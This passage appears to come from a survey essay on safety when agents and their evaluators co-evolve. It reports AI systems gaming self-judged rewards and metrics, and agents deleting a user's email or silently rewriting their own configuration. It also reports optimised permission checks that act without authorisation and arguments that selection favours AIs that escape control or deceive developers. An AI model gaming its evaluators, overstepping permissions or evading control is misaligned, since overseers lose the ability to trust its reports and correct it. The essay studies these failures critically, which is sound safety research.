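Scores can be compared across epochs only for roles assessed against a fixed source of truth, such as reviewers on the anchor and coders on executable tests. A writer's acceptance rate changes meaning each time the reviewer is replaced. In smaller experiments, the writer in the full system ended with 90% of its papers accepted, compared with 100% for the writer that faced a fixed reviewer. These rates don't establish which writer was better, because each came from the run's own reviewer. The reviewers can be compared on the anchor papers, where the full system's reviewer judged 95% correctly, with a margin of error of about ten points, and the fixed reviewer judged 78% correctly.

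Replacements also reorder the agents. The developers compared the rankings before and after each replacement using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is unchanged and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. In all three tasks, the correlation settled well below 1 and stayed there as new evidence came in, while in the control without erasure it stayed at 0.90 or higher. The best family of agents survived the replacements, but many others changed rank. If a developer had chosen the top few agents for careful safety testing, the search might be building on different ones after the next checkpoint.

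A better anchor score doesn't guarantee better judgement during the search. The developers tested this on DeepSWE, a benchmark of programming tasks, where the system evolves coders and code reviewers together. They compared each reviewer's verdicts with the results of tests it never saw. Of the seven reviewers that came after the initial one, six accepted between 82% and 100% of the patches that failed the tests. One of these six had raised the anchor score from 0.22 to 0.36, yet it accepted 92% of failing patches, a higher share than two earlier reviewers with lower anchor scores. Only the last reviewer, with an anchor score of 0.48, rejected most failing patches, but it also rejected most of the correct ones.

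The best coder came from a stage when the reviewers were still accepting nearly everything. At low reasoning effort, it solved 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), compared with 21 (75.0%) for the coder from a search with a fixed evaluator. The tests are external and executable, so the scores are comparable, but a difference of two tasks is weak evidence that co-evolving the reviewer helped.

### Judges that prefer their own work

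The writer and the reviewer in the paper-writing experiments both run on GPT-5.5. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted 45% of the human-written papers and between 64% and 86% of the AI-written ones, depending on the writer, or 1.42 to 1.91 times the human rate. The table compares this reviewer with three others, and the last column gives their verdicts on the same 100 papers by the best co-evolved writer.

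| Reviewer | Accuracy on human papers | Human papers accepted | AI papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt from Sakana AI | 63% | 13% | 5% |
| Published reviewer from an earlier self-improving system | 73% | 25% | 40% |
| Reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search | 88% | 45% | 86% |
| Reviewer evolved with the adversarial pool | 80% | 32% | 31% |

The reviewer that was most accurate on human papers also accepted AI papers most readily. This could not be seen in its accuracy, because the anchor contained only human papers. The adversarial pool brought the acceptance rates for human and AI papers together, but the new reviewer's accuracy was 80%, down from 84% for the one it replaced. It accepted 32% of human papers, although half deserved acceptance by the anchor's standard. Equal acceptance rates also do not prove that the reviewer was fair, since no human expert judged the AI papers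 and nobody knows how many deserved to pass.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found the same tendency in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using criteria that a program can verify, such as whether an answer follows a formatting instruction. When an answer failed a criterion, some judging models were over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it themselves. Averaging several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it. Hiding the author's name barely helps either. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, showing judges who wrote each answer changed their bias by only about 8%. The judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family. It is still unclear whether models are also lenient towards their own unsafe answers. *ADVERSA* (2026) looked for this effect in attempts to make models misbehave,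 but its 15 conversations were too few to tell.

A system's own grader can therefore create an apparent lead. The Red Queen developers also evolved a prover, which writes solutions to mathematical olympiad problems, together with a grader. Three graders marked the proofs out of 7, including the one that had evolved with the prover. The co-evolved prover averaged 4.33, ahead of 4.07 for a static, human-designed pipeline. Without the system's own grader, the co-evolved prover averaged 4.03 and the static pipeline 4.08, so the lead disappears. The two independent graders gave full marks to 40% and 45% of the co-evolved prover's proofs, while its own grader gave full marks to 60%.

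The developers report this breakdown themselves. When only the independent graders are counted, the prover still beat the one from the fixed-evaluator search, by 4.03 to 3.60. The system's own grader also agreed best with human marks on a separate set of proofs, so it may have detected merit that the others missed. But the human-marked proofs did not come from this prover, and with 20 problems the uncertainty is about 0.4 points either way. The writers' advantage is more robust, since leaving the system's own reviewer out of the panel lowers the ratio of acceptance rates only from 1.86 to about 1.70.

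### Drift in self-rewarding training

In self-rewarding training, the agent and evaluator are the same model, which produces answers, scores them, and is then trained on the scores. Some human input usually remains. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that many of these methods start from a model trained with human supervision, or use prompts and judging formats that people wrote.

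In the crudest version, the model sets its own reward directly. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small models this way. On summarisation, the reward soon reached about 0.95, while measured quality was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for a model trained on measured quality. The self-grading model overrated its summaries by 0.92 when its grades set its reward and by 0.55 when they did not affect it.

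More realistic systems have the model judge whether an answer is correct, and reward the answers that pass. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested this kind of training on a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, which answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers, and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou kept accuracy low by having the model answer without its usual reasoning, and checked the answers against a key that was hidden from the model both when it answered and when it judged. Over two rounds of training, the share of answers that the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%.

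Judges from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted more of the model's wrong answers than before, and a panel that required three model families to agree accepted 65% of them, up from 44%. Zhou then trained the model against the whole panel, which made the problem worse because the model learned to satisfy all three judges at once. In a control, Zhou rewarded the model for matching the answer key instead, and the gap did not grow.

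Simple arithmetic limits the size of the gap. Let *a* be the share of correct answers, *f* the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers, and *m* the rate at which it rejects correct ones. The judge's pass rate exceeds the true accuracy by

$$(1-a)f - am \le 1 - a.$$

When a model is right 20% of the time, its self-judged score can overstate its accuracy by up to 80 points. When the model could reason before answering and was right 84% of the time, the score overstated its accuracy by only about 9 points. Self-judged scores are therefore least reliable on tasks where the agent often fails, which are the tasks co-evolved training is designed to find.

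On these problems, Zhou cut the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers from 72% to 1.2% by having it write down its own answer before comparing it with the submitted one. When Zhou trained the model on verdicts from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the submitted answer, that rate stayed at zero. The method requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that has to match exactly. On programming problems, it made the smallest judge worse. There is no single answer to write down first when judging a long research report or an agent's conduct with someone's files.

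Using a different model as judge may also help. In *Co-RL* (2026), two models supervised each other and ended training about 22 percentage points more accurate on a mathematics test than models that learned from their own majority answers, a method that increasingly rewarded popular mistakes. But when Zhou trained a Qwen model against a Llama judge, a gap of 40 points remained. The results may differ because the supervising model in *Co-RL* supplies an answer to match, while Zhou's Llama judge was shown an answer and judged it.

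### How small can an anchor be?

*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Double Ratchet, a system that evolves an agent's skills together with the metric that scores them. The metric combines small programs that each detect one kind of flaw. The search rewards metrics that agree with an anchor of only ten labelled items and, on unlabelled outputs, with a consensus. A second anchor, kept out of the search, serves as an audit.

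On programming, database queries and report writing, the agents improved by 88% to 110% as much as the same system did with the true answers or the best available scoring guide. When Zhang and colleagues removed the safeguards that tie the metric to the anchor, the metric degenerated into a detector that found nothing useful. Even with the safeguards in place, the agents learned to game the metric in the report-writing task. A separate judge outside the loop caught this, and changing one detector fixed it.

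Ten anchor items are enough to steer a search but far too few to measure an evaluator's error rate. An evaluator that judges all ten correctly could still be wrong on a quarter of all cases. Tuning the evaluator on a small anchor set makes the set even less informative. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge whose developers adjusted it on 15 labelled cases until it agreed with people on 80% of them. On the full set of 54 cases, it agreed with people on 51.9%.

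The rule for replacing evaluators also matters. *DecoEvo* (2026) accepts a new generator of scoring criteria only if it improves on at least one audit measure without getting materially worse on any other. The Red Queen system uses a weighted average, which let it accept a reviewer that was stricter but less accurate. The *DecoEvo* rule would be better for safety, because a gain in coding judgement shouldn't offset a loss in detecting damage.

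### What would an anchor for harm contain?

The anchors in the Red Queen experiments are decisions on papers, marks for proofs, and verdicts on code. They all measure the quality of work, so nothing in them would stop the search from choosing an evaluator that overlooks harm. One evolved code reviewer had an instruction to "fail only for an actual exposed secret or dangerous permission" in files that look related to security. This may be a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but the search selected the reviewer for agreeing with ordinary code-review decisions, which don't show how many real security problems it would miss.

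A safety anchor would need records of what agents did as well as their final results, because an agent can finish a task correctly but delete someone's files along the way. People would have to label whether each record shows harm and how serious the harm is. The anchor would also need harmless cases that look alarming, or an evaluator could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

Average accuracy is a poor way to choose between evaluators of harm. If 10 of 100 cases are harmful, an evaluator that calls every case harmless is right 90% of the time. An evaluator that catches all ten harmful cases but wrongly flags 15 harmless ones is right 85% of the time, so it would be replaced by the first. Including equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases avoids this mistake, but the average still gives missed harms and false alarms equal weight. A developer would have to track missed harms separately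 and compare each new evaluator with a fixed limit as well as with its predecessor, to keep small losses from adding up over many replacements.

The anchor would also need to be large. An evaluator that catches all of 50 harmful cases could still be missing nearly 6% of harms, at the usual 95% confidence level. To support a claim that it misses fewer than 1%, it would have to catch all of about 300 harmful cases that the search had not used to choose the evaluator.

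Erasing scores when the evaluator changes would need an exception for harms that a person has confirmed, which should stay on the agent's record. Otherwise, if an evaluator flags an agent for destroying data and a new evaluator then takes over, the flag disappears from the search's statistics and no longer counts against the agent. The Red Queen design allows developers to keep the raw outputs and logs, so the new evaluator could judge the incident again.

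*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to find out why a score has changed. The current judge regularly rescores a fixed set of items that people have labelled. The agent can't affect those items, so if the judge's scores on them shift, the judge has changed. In tests where the judging model was silently switched to another version, the method detected the change in all 60 runs. But even a good safety anchor like this would fall behind, because its cases describe behaviour that people had seen when they built it. If the agent started doing something harmful that none of the items covered, the judge's results on them would stay perfect.

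Suppose the anchor contains agents that delete files, and the evolving agents start keeping backups for less time. The evaluator may never have seen a case like this, and its score on the anchor would not change. Zhou's experiment suggests that selection can find such gaps. Of the 255 wrong answers that all three model families newly accepted after training, 117 were to questions where none of the three had accepted the earlier wrong answer.

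The adversarial pool is one way to bring new behaviour into the test, but it works without human labels only because it treats every paper in the pool as one to reject. This would be a bad rule for harm, since most of what an evaluator accepts is probably harmless, so people would have to label the new cases. With checkpoints at powers of two, the last one in a run of 12,288 evaluations comes at 8,192. Even if people labelled new cases at every checkpoint, they would label none during the final third of the search.

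## What becomes of safety claims when selection has no fixed criterion?

Labelled cases work as an anchor because somebody knows what the search should produce. Open-ended search in its purest form has no such target, so a developer can't argue that its agents are safe because the search selected them for safe behaviour. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) asked in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* whether anyone can control such a search at all. They made few confident recommendations, but later work has built on their account of where control can fail.

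### Three levels of objective

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish what the designer wants (the ideal objective), the pressures the algorithm applies (explicit incentives) and the drives the resulting agents acquire (agent incentives). The ideal objective usually includes safety, even if nobody writes it down.

In ordinary training, the explicit incentive is close to a direct statement of the ideal objective. For example, a designer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. The incentive can still be wrong, as when a robotic vacuum cleaner that earns points for collecting dirt might learn to puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt repeatedly. But the designer can at least compare the reward with the intended objective and look for differences.

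An open-ended search is harder to check this way because its explicit incentive is based on a guess about which conditions will lead to good results. POET favours unfamiliar obstacle courses in the hope that variety will produce walkers that nobody could train directly, but we can't tell from this rule what those walkers will do. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the conditions for innovation but does not choose the products.

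An agent's incentives can also differ from the explicit incentives that shaped it, as biological evolution shows. Suppose evolution had aimed to create beneficial general intelligence. Its explicit incentive, to survive and reproduce, has no obvious connection with that aim, yet it produced human beings. People act on drives that used to serve reproduction, such as hunger and sexual desire, rather than pursuing reproduction itself. In rich countries, more people now die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation, and contraception has separated sex from reproduction. These drives stopped matching the incentive when the environment changed. Co-evolved training constantly changes the environment, so the same mismatch could arise within a single run.

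Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that, in an open-ended search, it may be desirable for agents to depart from the incentives that produced them. People can reason about where their desires come from and decide to pursue something else, and a society devoted only to reproduction would have no use for creativity, justice or love. They contrast this with a standard fear in AI safety, a machine that turns the planet into paperclips because it never questions its objective.

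This is a good reason not to equate safety with following the search's incentives, but it gives little reason to expect departures from them to go well, because we judge the human case by values that evolution gave us. Ecoffet and colleagues call it an open question whether other agents would arrive at similar values. Either way, a developer can't infer how the agents will behave from the incentives alone.

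Their examples from biology suggest that control is easier when people select individual animals for a trait they can observe than when they must predict how a whole system will respond. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and it took only 30 generations to breed tame foxes. But when people released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, the toads devastated the ecology and had no effect on the pest.

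### Novelty and learnability

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, gave open-endedness a formal definition. A system produces a sequence of artefacts, which may be designs, programs or trained agents, and an observer tries to predict later artefacts from earlier ones. Let *ℓ*(*t*, *T*) be the observer's loss, or prediction error, on artefact *T* after seeing the first *t* artefacts. The system is novel if, for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a still later artefact *T′* with

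$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)].$$

It is learnable if a longer history always helps, so that for all *t* < *t′* < *T*

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t', T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)].$$

A system is open-ended for that observer if it shows both novelty and learnability. In this invented example, the errors increase along each row, which shows novelty, and decrease down each column, which shows learnability.

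| Artefacts seen so far | Error on artefact 60 | Error on artefact 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 5 |
| 50 | 1 | 2 |

A television showing random static is not open-ended, because the observer soon learns all there is to know about it and later static is no harder to predict. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels isn't open-ended either, because watching past channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

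Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse that can't understand it or a superintelligent alien who has nothing to learn from it. It also depends on how long the observer watches. AdA, a DeepMind agent trained on a space of 25 billion possible tasks, kept developing new abilities for about a month before the novelty levelled off. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to stop as well, once its walkers can cross every course its settings allow. If people could no longer understand what a system produces, it would no longer be learnable for them, and so it would no longer be open-ended for them.

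Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness concerns how predictable a system's products are and leaves open how the system selects them. They count AlphaGo as open-ended because its successive versions kept surprising expert players who were learning from it, yet its criterion, winning at Go, never changed. A system can therefore be open-ended with a fixed criterion, and an argument about unpredictable products doesn't automatically apply to every search without a fixed criterion.

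### When does a safety certificate lapse?

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, build on this definition to argue that safety research must come before the deployment of open-ended agents. They treat safety as a property of everything that a system will go on to produce. If *h* is the harm from an artefact and *M<sub>t</sub>* is what the observer's model predicts after *t* artefacts, the estimated risk of a future artefact is

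$$R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t].$$

The artefact is acceptably safe if this risk is no higher than a limit *ε*. A safety certificate fails if there are times *t* < *t′* < *t\** such that

$$R_t(A_{t'}) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad R_t(A_{t^*}) > \varepsilon.$$

Suppose harm is 1 if an agent destroys data and 0 otherwise, and the risk limit is 0.01. After one month of a search, a developer estimates the risk at 0.005 for the agents of month 2 and 0.03 for those of month 12. A certificate based on the agents of month 2 does not cover the agents of month 12.

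But both estimates are made at the same time. The developer in this example already expects month 12 to be too risky, and can give the certificate an expiry date. It would be more worrying if the developer estimated the risk for month 12 at 0.005 and then found in month 12 that it was 0.03. The condition doesn't cover this case because it never compares an early estimate with later evidence. A better version would be *R<sub>t</sub>*(*A<sub>t\*</sub>*) ≤ *ε* < *R<sub>t\*</sub>*(*A<sub>t\*</sub>*), which compares estimates of the same agent's risk before and after it appears.

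Both versions define a lapse, but neither gives a reason to expect one. Sheth and colleagues offer as a reason incidents with OpenClaw, a program that lets language models act on a user's computer. One agent had been told to ask before acting, but the software dropped that instruction when it condensed the agent's full working memory, and the agent began deleting the user's email. Another agent scheduled a nightly task that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Neither agent came from an open-ended search, so the incidents are better evidence that a constraint is fragile when an agent can lose or rewrite it.

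### Does unpredictability mean harm?

The novelty condition makes later products harder to predict, and Sheth and colleagues conclude that this limits anyone's ability to foresee harm. That is true, but products that are harder to predict aren't necessarily more harmful. Experts could not predict the moves of AlphaGo's later versions, but those moves only placed stones on a board, so being unpredictable did not make them harmful.

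The condition also requires less unpredictability than it seems to. Take a system whose artefacts are the numbers 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, so that artefact *T* is 1 − 1/*T*, and an observer who always guesses that later numbers will equal the latest one. The error is then

$$\ell(t, T) = \frac{1}{t} - \frac{1}{T}.$$

The observer's error increases with *T* and decreases with *t*, so this dull system is open-ended for this observer. An observer who has seen 100 numbers will never be wrong by more than 0.01. If harm depended smoothly on such numbers, a certificate issued after the first 100 could remain valid forever. In other systems, the errors may grow without limit, and the definition does not distinguish the two cases.

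Sheth and colleagues concede part of this. They also write a version of the lapse condition for alignment, replacing harm with a measure of departure from human values. They note that this failure does not follow from novelty and learnability alone, because it requires a notion of human values, which those two conditions do not include.

They also claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "Impossible Triangle", in which improving any two must worsen the third. They call the trade-off structural but don't prove it. To illustrate it, they cite OpenClaw's reported growth to more than 300,000 users within 60 days and to over 5,400 add-on skills, and an audit that found 512 vulnerabilities in the skill registry. Without a slower or less varied registry for comparison, these figures can't show that speed or variety caused the vulnerabilities.

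A strict trade-off can hold only among systems that already make the best use of their resources. A badly built search may be slow, repetitive and dangerous, and repairing it could improve all three. A weaker trade-off is much more plausible. Checking takes time, so a search that produces new kinds of agent faster than people can examine them must either wait or continue unchecked. The advice that Sheth and colleagues draw from the triangle depends only on this weaker version. They want developers to make the trade-off explicit and allow more free exploration in games and art than in robotics or medicine.

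### Does selection favour selfish agents?

The argument does not include a reason for the search to move towards harm. Hendrycks (2023) offers one in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argues that natural selection operates wherever competing things vary and tends to favour the selfish ones, so competition among companies and militaries will produce AI agents that deceive others and gain power.

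*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, describes a related argument that three researchers published in PNAS in April 2026. They say that any imperfect control over the reproduction of AI systems will select most strongly for traits that help a system escape that control, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Animal breeding made domesticated species easier to control, but AI developers select for intelligence, which may make their systems better at deceiving them.

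This argument doesn't need anyone to choose an objective, so it suits searches without a fixed criterion particularly well. But it does depend on what determines which agents get copied. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that Darwinian selection can produce selfish and aggressive creatures in software as well as in biology, but holds that the danger depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that people select AI for being useful, which should make it sycophantic rather than domineering.

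Selection in co-evolutionary systems lies somewhere between selective breeding and natural selection. In Habitats, people wrote the survival rule, and an agent can affect its own survival only by scoring well. But unlike dog breeders, they did not choose which traits the rule favours, because the system writes the rewards. Agents have more influence over their survival when the judge is also a model, since a persuasive answer can earn a high score without being correct, as in Zhou's experiment with self-judged mathematics. A developer can examine this influence by listing every route by which an agent's output affects which agents the program copies. The argument that selection will favour selfish agents is weaker when there are fewer such routes.

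### The self-evolution trilemma

Another possible reason is that a closed system gradually loses the information that kept it safe. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that no society of agents can combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation from human input and constant safety, and calls this the self-evolution trilemma. Moltbook is a forum for AI agents, similar to Reddit, that opened in January 2026.

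Their proof treats the agents as a probability distribution over texts. An ideal distribution, *π\**, gives every text the probability it should have by human safety standards, and almost all of its probability falls on a set of safe texts. In each round, the agents write *N* texts, may filter them with a rule of their own, and then retrain to make the remaining texts as likely as possible. Isolation means that the next round receives no information about *π\** beyond what the current agents already carry.

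Suppose that the agents refuse a rare kind of dangerous request in one text out of 1,000, and that they write 1,000 texts per round. The chance that a round contains no such refusal is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%. Wang and colleagues then assume that if neither the refusal nor anything similar appears in the data, retraining tends to make it less likely. They call this assumption locality of maintenance. Repeated misses let the refusal fade away, and the agents drift from the ideal. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

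$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, P_t) = \sum_z \pi^*(z) \log \frac{\pi^*(z)}{P_t(z)},$$

where *P<sub>t</sub>* is the agents' distribution in round *t*.

This mechanism is plausible, but the proof does not establish the impossibility claimed in the abstract. Its final result is that if training reaches a stage at which some safe behaviours are very rare, isolated self-evolution "typically" moves away from the ideal. Another step shows that the agents' information about *π\** can't increase without outside help, but it could stay the same. The locality of maintenance assumption also excludes the possibility that training on quite different texts preserves rare refusals.

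The measure of safety is an even bigger problem, because it counts any loss of variety as a loss of safety. Suppose the ideal distribution gives ten safe answers a probability of 10% each. One system gives 91% to a single safe answer and 1% to each of the other nine. A second gives 9% to each of the ten and the remaining 10% to dangerous answers. The divergence is about 1.85 for the harmless but repetitive system and about 0.11 for the dangerous one, so a proof that divergence must rise does not show that harm must rise.

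The experiments do not test the theorem either. Wang and colleagues found that safety declined over 20 rounds in two systems built on Qwen3-8B, but one used reinforcement learning and the other stored notes in a memory, so neither retrained in the way the proof assumes.

The evidence from Moltbook consists of conversations, including one in which agents adopted a mock religion called Crustafarianism and another in which they went along with a thread about destroying human civilisation. The forum was not a closed system, although Wang and colleagues present it as one. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) analysed 226,938 posts from the site. Agents there wake at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person is prompting them. Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts to classify, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced. None of the six viral phenomena that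 Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

Irregular timing can have other causes, but evidence from a 44-hour shutdown supports Li's interpretation. Agents needed a person to reconnect them afterwards, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

Most of the systems described earlier aren't isolated either. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, for example, is anchored to human decisions, but that anchor covers only the quality of work, so the system is effectively isolated with respect to harm.

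*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026), which appeared nine months after the trilemma paper, still treats it as an open question whether a loop without human input can preserve a safety property. The main remedies that Wang and colleagues propose, such as an outside verifier, a return to an earlier safe version and fresh data from the real world, all make the loop less isolated.

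### Can open-endedness help?

Some researchers expect open-ended systems to become safer on their own or to make other systems safer. Methods that generate unfamiliar environments can also generate unfamiliar attacks, and training against those attacks makes agents more robust. Sheth and colleagues agree that this is an important argument for open-ended methods, but reply that the search may still produce failures outside the range anyone has tested. KataGo's repeated losses to newly trained attackers support their reply.

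Cooperation might also emerge among agents without anyone designing it. *MoltNet* (2026) cites a finding that Moltbook posts with instructions others could act on were more likely to draw replies warning against unsafe behaviour. Humans are heavily involved in the site, so it is hard to say how much of this came from the agents. Even real cooperation does not guarantee safety, because agents can also cooperate to do harm.

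A better reply is that fixed objectives don't guarantee safety either, because agents exploit them too, as the imaginary vacuum cleaner does. In the *Hyperagents* (2026) experiments, agents rewrote their own code and their own method of improvement, while people set the tasks and metrics in advance and kept the test tasks hidden. *Hyperagents* acknowledges that this prevents leaks but doesn't stop agents from gaming the scores they train on. An open-ended search therefore gives up less safety than it might appear to, because a developer with a fixed objective also needs a separate test for harm.

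### Constraints instead of objectives

Developers who can't specify what a search should produce may still be able to specify what the resulting agents must not do. Minimal criterion coevolution keeps every candidate that meets a minimum requirement instead of ranking them, and that requirement could be a safety condition, such as never writing files outside an assigned folder. Every survivor would then meet the condition, as far as the test can detect, whatever else it had learned. Sheth and colleagues suggest building constraints into this method, along with limits on how far each new artefact may differ from known safe ones.

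Ecoffet and colleagues propose a harder version as a benchmark, in which the search must find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes the robot into a wall. A pass mark is not enough, because a behaviour fails the test only after the robot has crashed. The search would have to predict which candidates are dangerous before trying them, and it is least able to do that for the most unfamiliar ones.

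The constraint also has to be somewhere the agents can't change it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if a program can rewrite all of its own source code, some sequence of changes will remove any safety rule written there, along with any evaluator that enforces it. The proof doesn't show that such a sequence is likely, but a developer who wants an unconditional guarantee has to enforce the rule from outside, with hardware or software the program can't modify.

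Even an outside gate lets some unsafe changes through if it relies on statistical judgement, and the errors accumulate. If a gate admitted an unsafe newcomer in one replacement out of 1,000, a run with 9,000 replacements, like POET's, would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of admitting none.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, works out what this means for a search that never stops. Let *δ<sub>n</sub>* be the gate's probability of accepting an unsafe change in round *n*, and TPR<sub>*n*</sub> its probability of accepting a safe one. Bounded risk requires the sum of all the *δ<sub>n</sub>* to be finite, and endless improvement requires the sum of the TPR<sub>*n*</sub> to be infinite. If the gate is a classifier, and safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features it uses, then

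$$\mathrm{TPR}_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\beta}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1.$$

A gate strict enough to push *δ<sub>n</sub>* towards zero therefore also pushes TPR<sub>*n*</sub> towards zero. If *δ<sub>n</sub>* shrinks like 1/*n<sup>p</sup>* with *p* above 1, the total improvement is finite. Some slower schedules avoid this limit, but the total remains small over any realistic period. In one calculation with a million rounds, the *δ<sub>n</sub>* add up to 1, and safe and unsafe changes lie one standard deviation apart on the classifier's scale. The classifier can then accept at most about 87 safe changes, compared with about 500,000 for a gate that requires proof.

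A proof gate can start from a version known to be safe by a margin *m* and use a number *L* such that changing the weights by a distance *r* moves the behaviour by at most *Lr*. Any change smaller than *m*/*L* is then safe. Scrivens tried this on a version of GPT-2 (a 2019 language model) with 147,456 adjustable weights. The gate accepted 35% of safe changes, but the guarantee relied on an estimated value of *L*. With a proven value, the method reached only 17,408 weights.

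The proof is only as good as its definition of safe behaviour, and nobody has a precise definition for an agent that handles people's email. The proof also covers only small changes to a known version, while open-ended search is meant to produce large ones. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes a general form of this conflict, in which what would make a system open-ended would also make it hard to constrain.

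In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary, unproven gates. Language models repeatedly rewrote small programs that check permissions before acting, usually to make them cheaper to run. A contract defined which actions were allowed, and each new version had to pass a full set of tests. In the paper's leading example, a program saves money by storing an action's approval and rechecking it only when a version number changes.

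After four rounds, the researchers added a rule that permission could also depend on a grant or classification elsewhere in the system. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 then acted without permission, although they had passed every earlier test. The unoptimised programs still worked correctly. The condition that Sheth and colleagues give for a lapse would not cover this case, because it concerns problems in new outputs, and here old programs became unsafe when the rules changed.

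The gate's design determined how long the failure lasted. In a further study of 48 searches, selection by old scores kept unsafe programs in 22 of them, even though each of those archives contained a correct alternative. When Zhang and colleagues rescored the programs under the new rules, all 48 selected programs passed the original tests. On a separate set of tests, 43 were fully correct, and 3 of the other 5 acted without permission. A gate also needs a rule for what to do when every candidate fails. Keeping the current program by default left unsafe programs running, but pausing or restoring a version that passed did not. In the main experiment, searches with these safeguards ended with correct programs that still cut running costs by more than 43%, not counting the cost of testing. So safeguards need not cancel the gains from a search, at least in small tasks with an exact contract.

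### Which claims survive?

The table sorts safety claims by what supports them when the search has no fixed criterion.

| Claim | What it rests on | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| This agent broke the rule in under 1% of these test cases. | An external test of one snapshot | Yes, whatever process produced the agent |
| No agent in this search can reach the internet. | A barrier that the agents can't change | Yes, while the barrier holds |
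| Every agent that ran had passed the current tests. | A gate and its records | Yes, but it covers only what the tests detect |
| Later agents will be as safe as today's. | A limit on how far the search can move, and evidence about everything within it | Rarely |
| The agents are safe because the search selected good ones. | A selection rule that measures harm | No |

Developers of a continuing search most need safety claims about later agents. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) gives one condition for such claims. It argues that when a system modifies itself, corrections learned from a limited number of examples keep their general guarantees only if the complexity of its models is bounded. Open-ended searches that add memory, tools or larger networks may have no such bound. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) leaves open which safety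 properties can hold across updates and under what assumptions.

Barriers support the firmest claims, but only narrow ones. Cutting off the internet does not stop an agent from giving a reader dangerous advice. Developers may also remove the barrier at deployment, because a useful agent often needs the access it lacked during the search. The claim then no longer applies to the agent people use.

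## What do fixed safety benchmarks show about agents that generate their own training?

A developer can check whether later agents are still safe by running the same safety test on each of them. The easiest way is to use a published benchmark, which typically contains several hundred harmful requests and a model that judges whether the agent complied. As long as the training doesn't use the benchmark, it is an external test, and a score of 60% means much the same in every generation.

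In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) used fixed safety benchmarks to test agents that improve themselves by changing their weights, memories, tools or workflow (the order in which an agent calls a language model and combines its answers). The agents generally got better at their tasks and less safe, which the researchers call misevolution. The results are good evidence that safety declined, but much weaker evidence that self-generated training caused the decline.

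### How Absolute Zero trains a model

Shao and colleagues report their most detailed results on self-generated training for a method introduced in *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025). One language model acts as both proposer and solver, and it learns from no outside data. Each task consists of a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. The solver sees part of the task and has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.

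The proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program on that input to get the correct output. The system discards programs that crash, use packages that could damage the computer, or give different outputs when run twice. Training can start from a single program that returns its input. After that, the proposer gets a few earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different.

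The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. If it succeeds in a share *s* of its attempts at a task, the proposer earns

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The proposer earns 0.875 for a task that the solver completes once in eight attempts, 0.5 for one it completes four times, and nothing for one it always or never completes. The reward therefore favours tasks that are barely possible, whereas SCOPE's Challenger earns the most for tasks of medium difficulty. On mathematics and coding benchmarks, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model rose from 40.2 to 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best similar model trained on problems collected by people.

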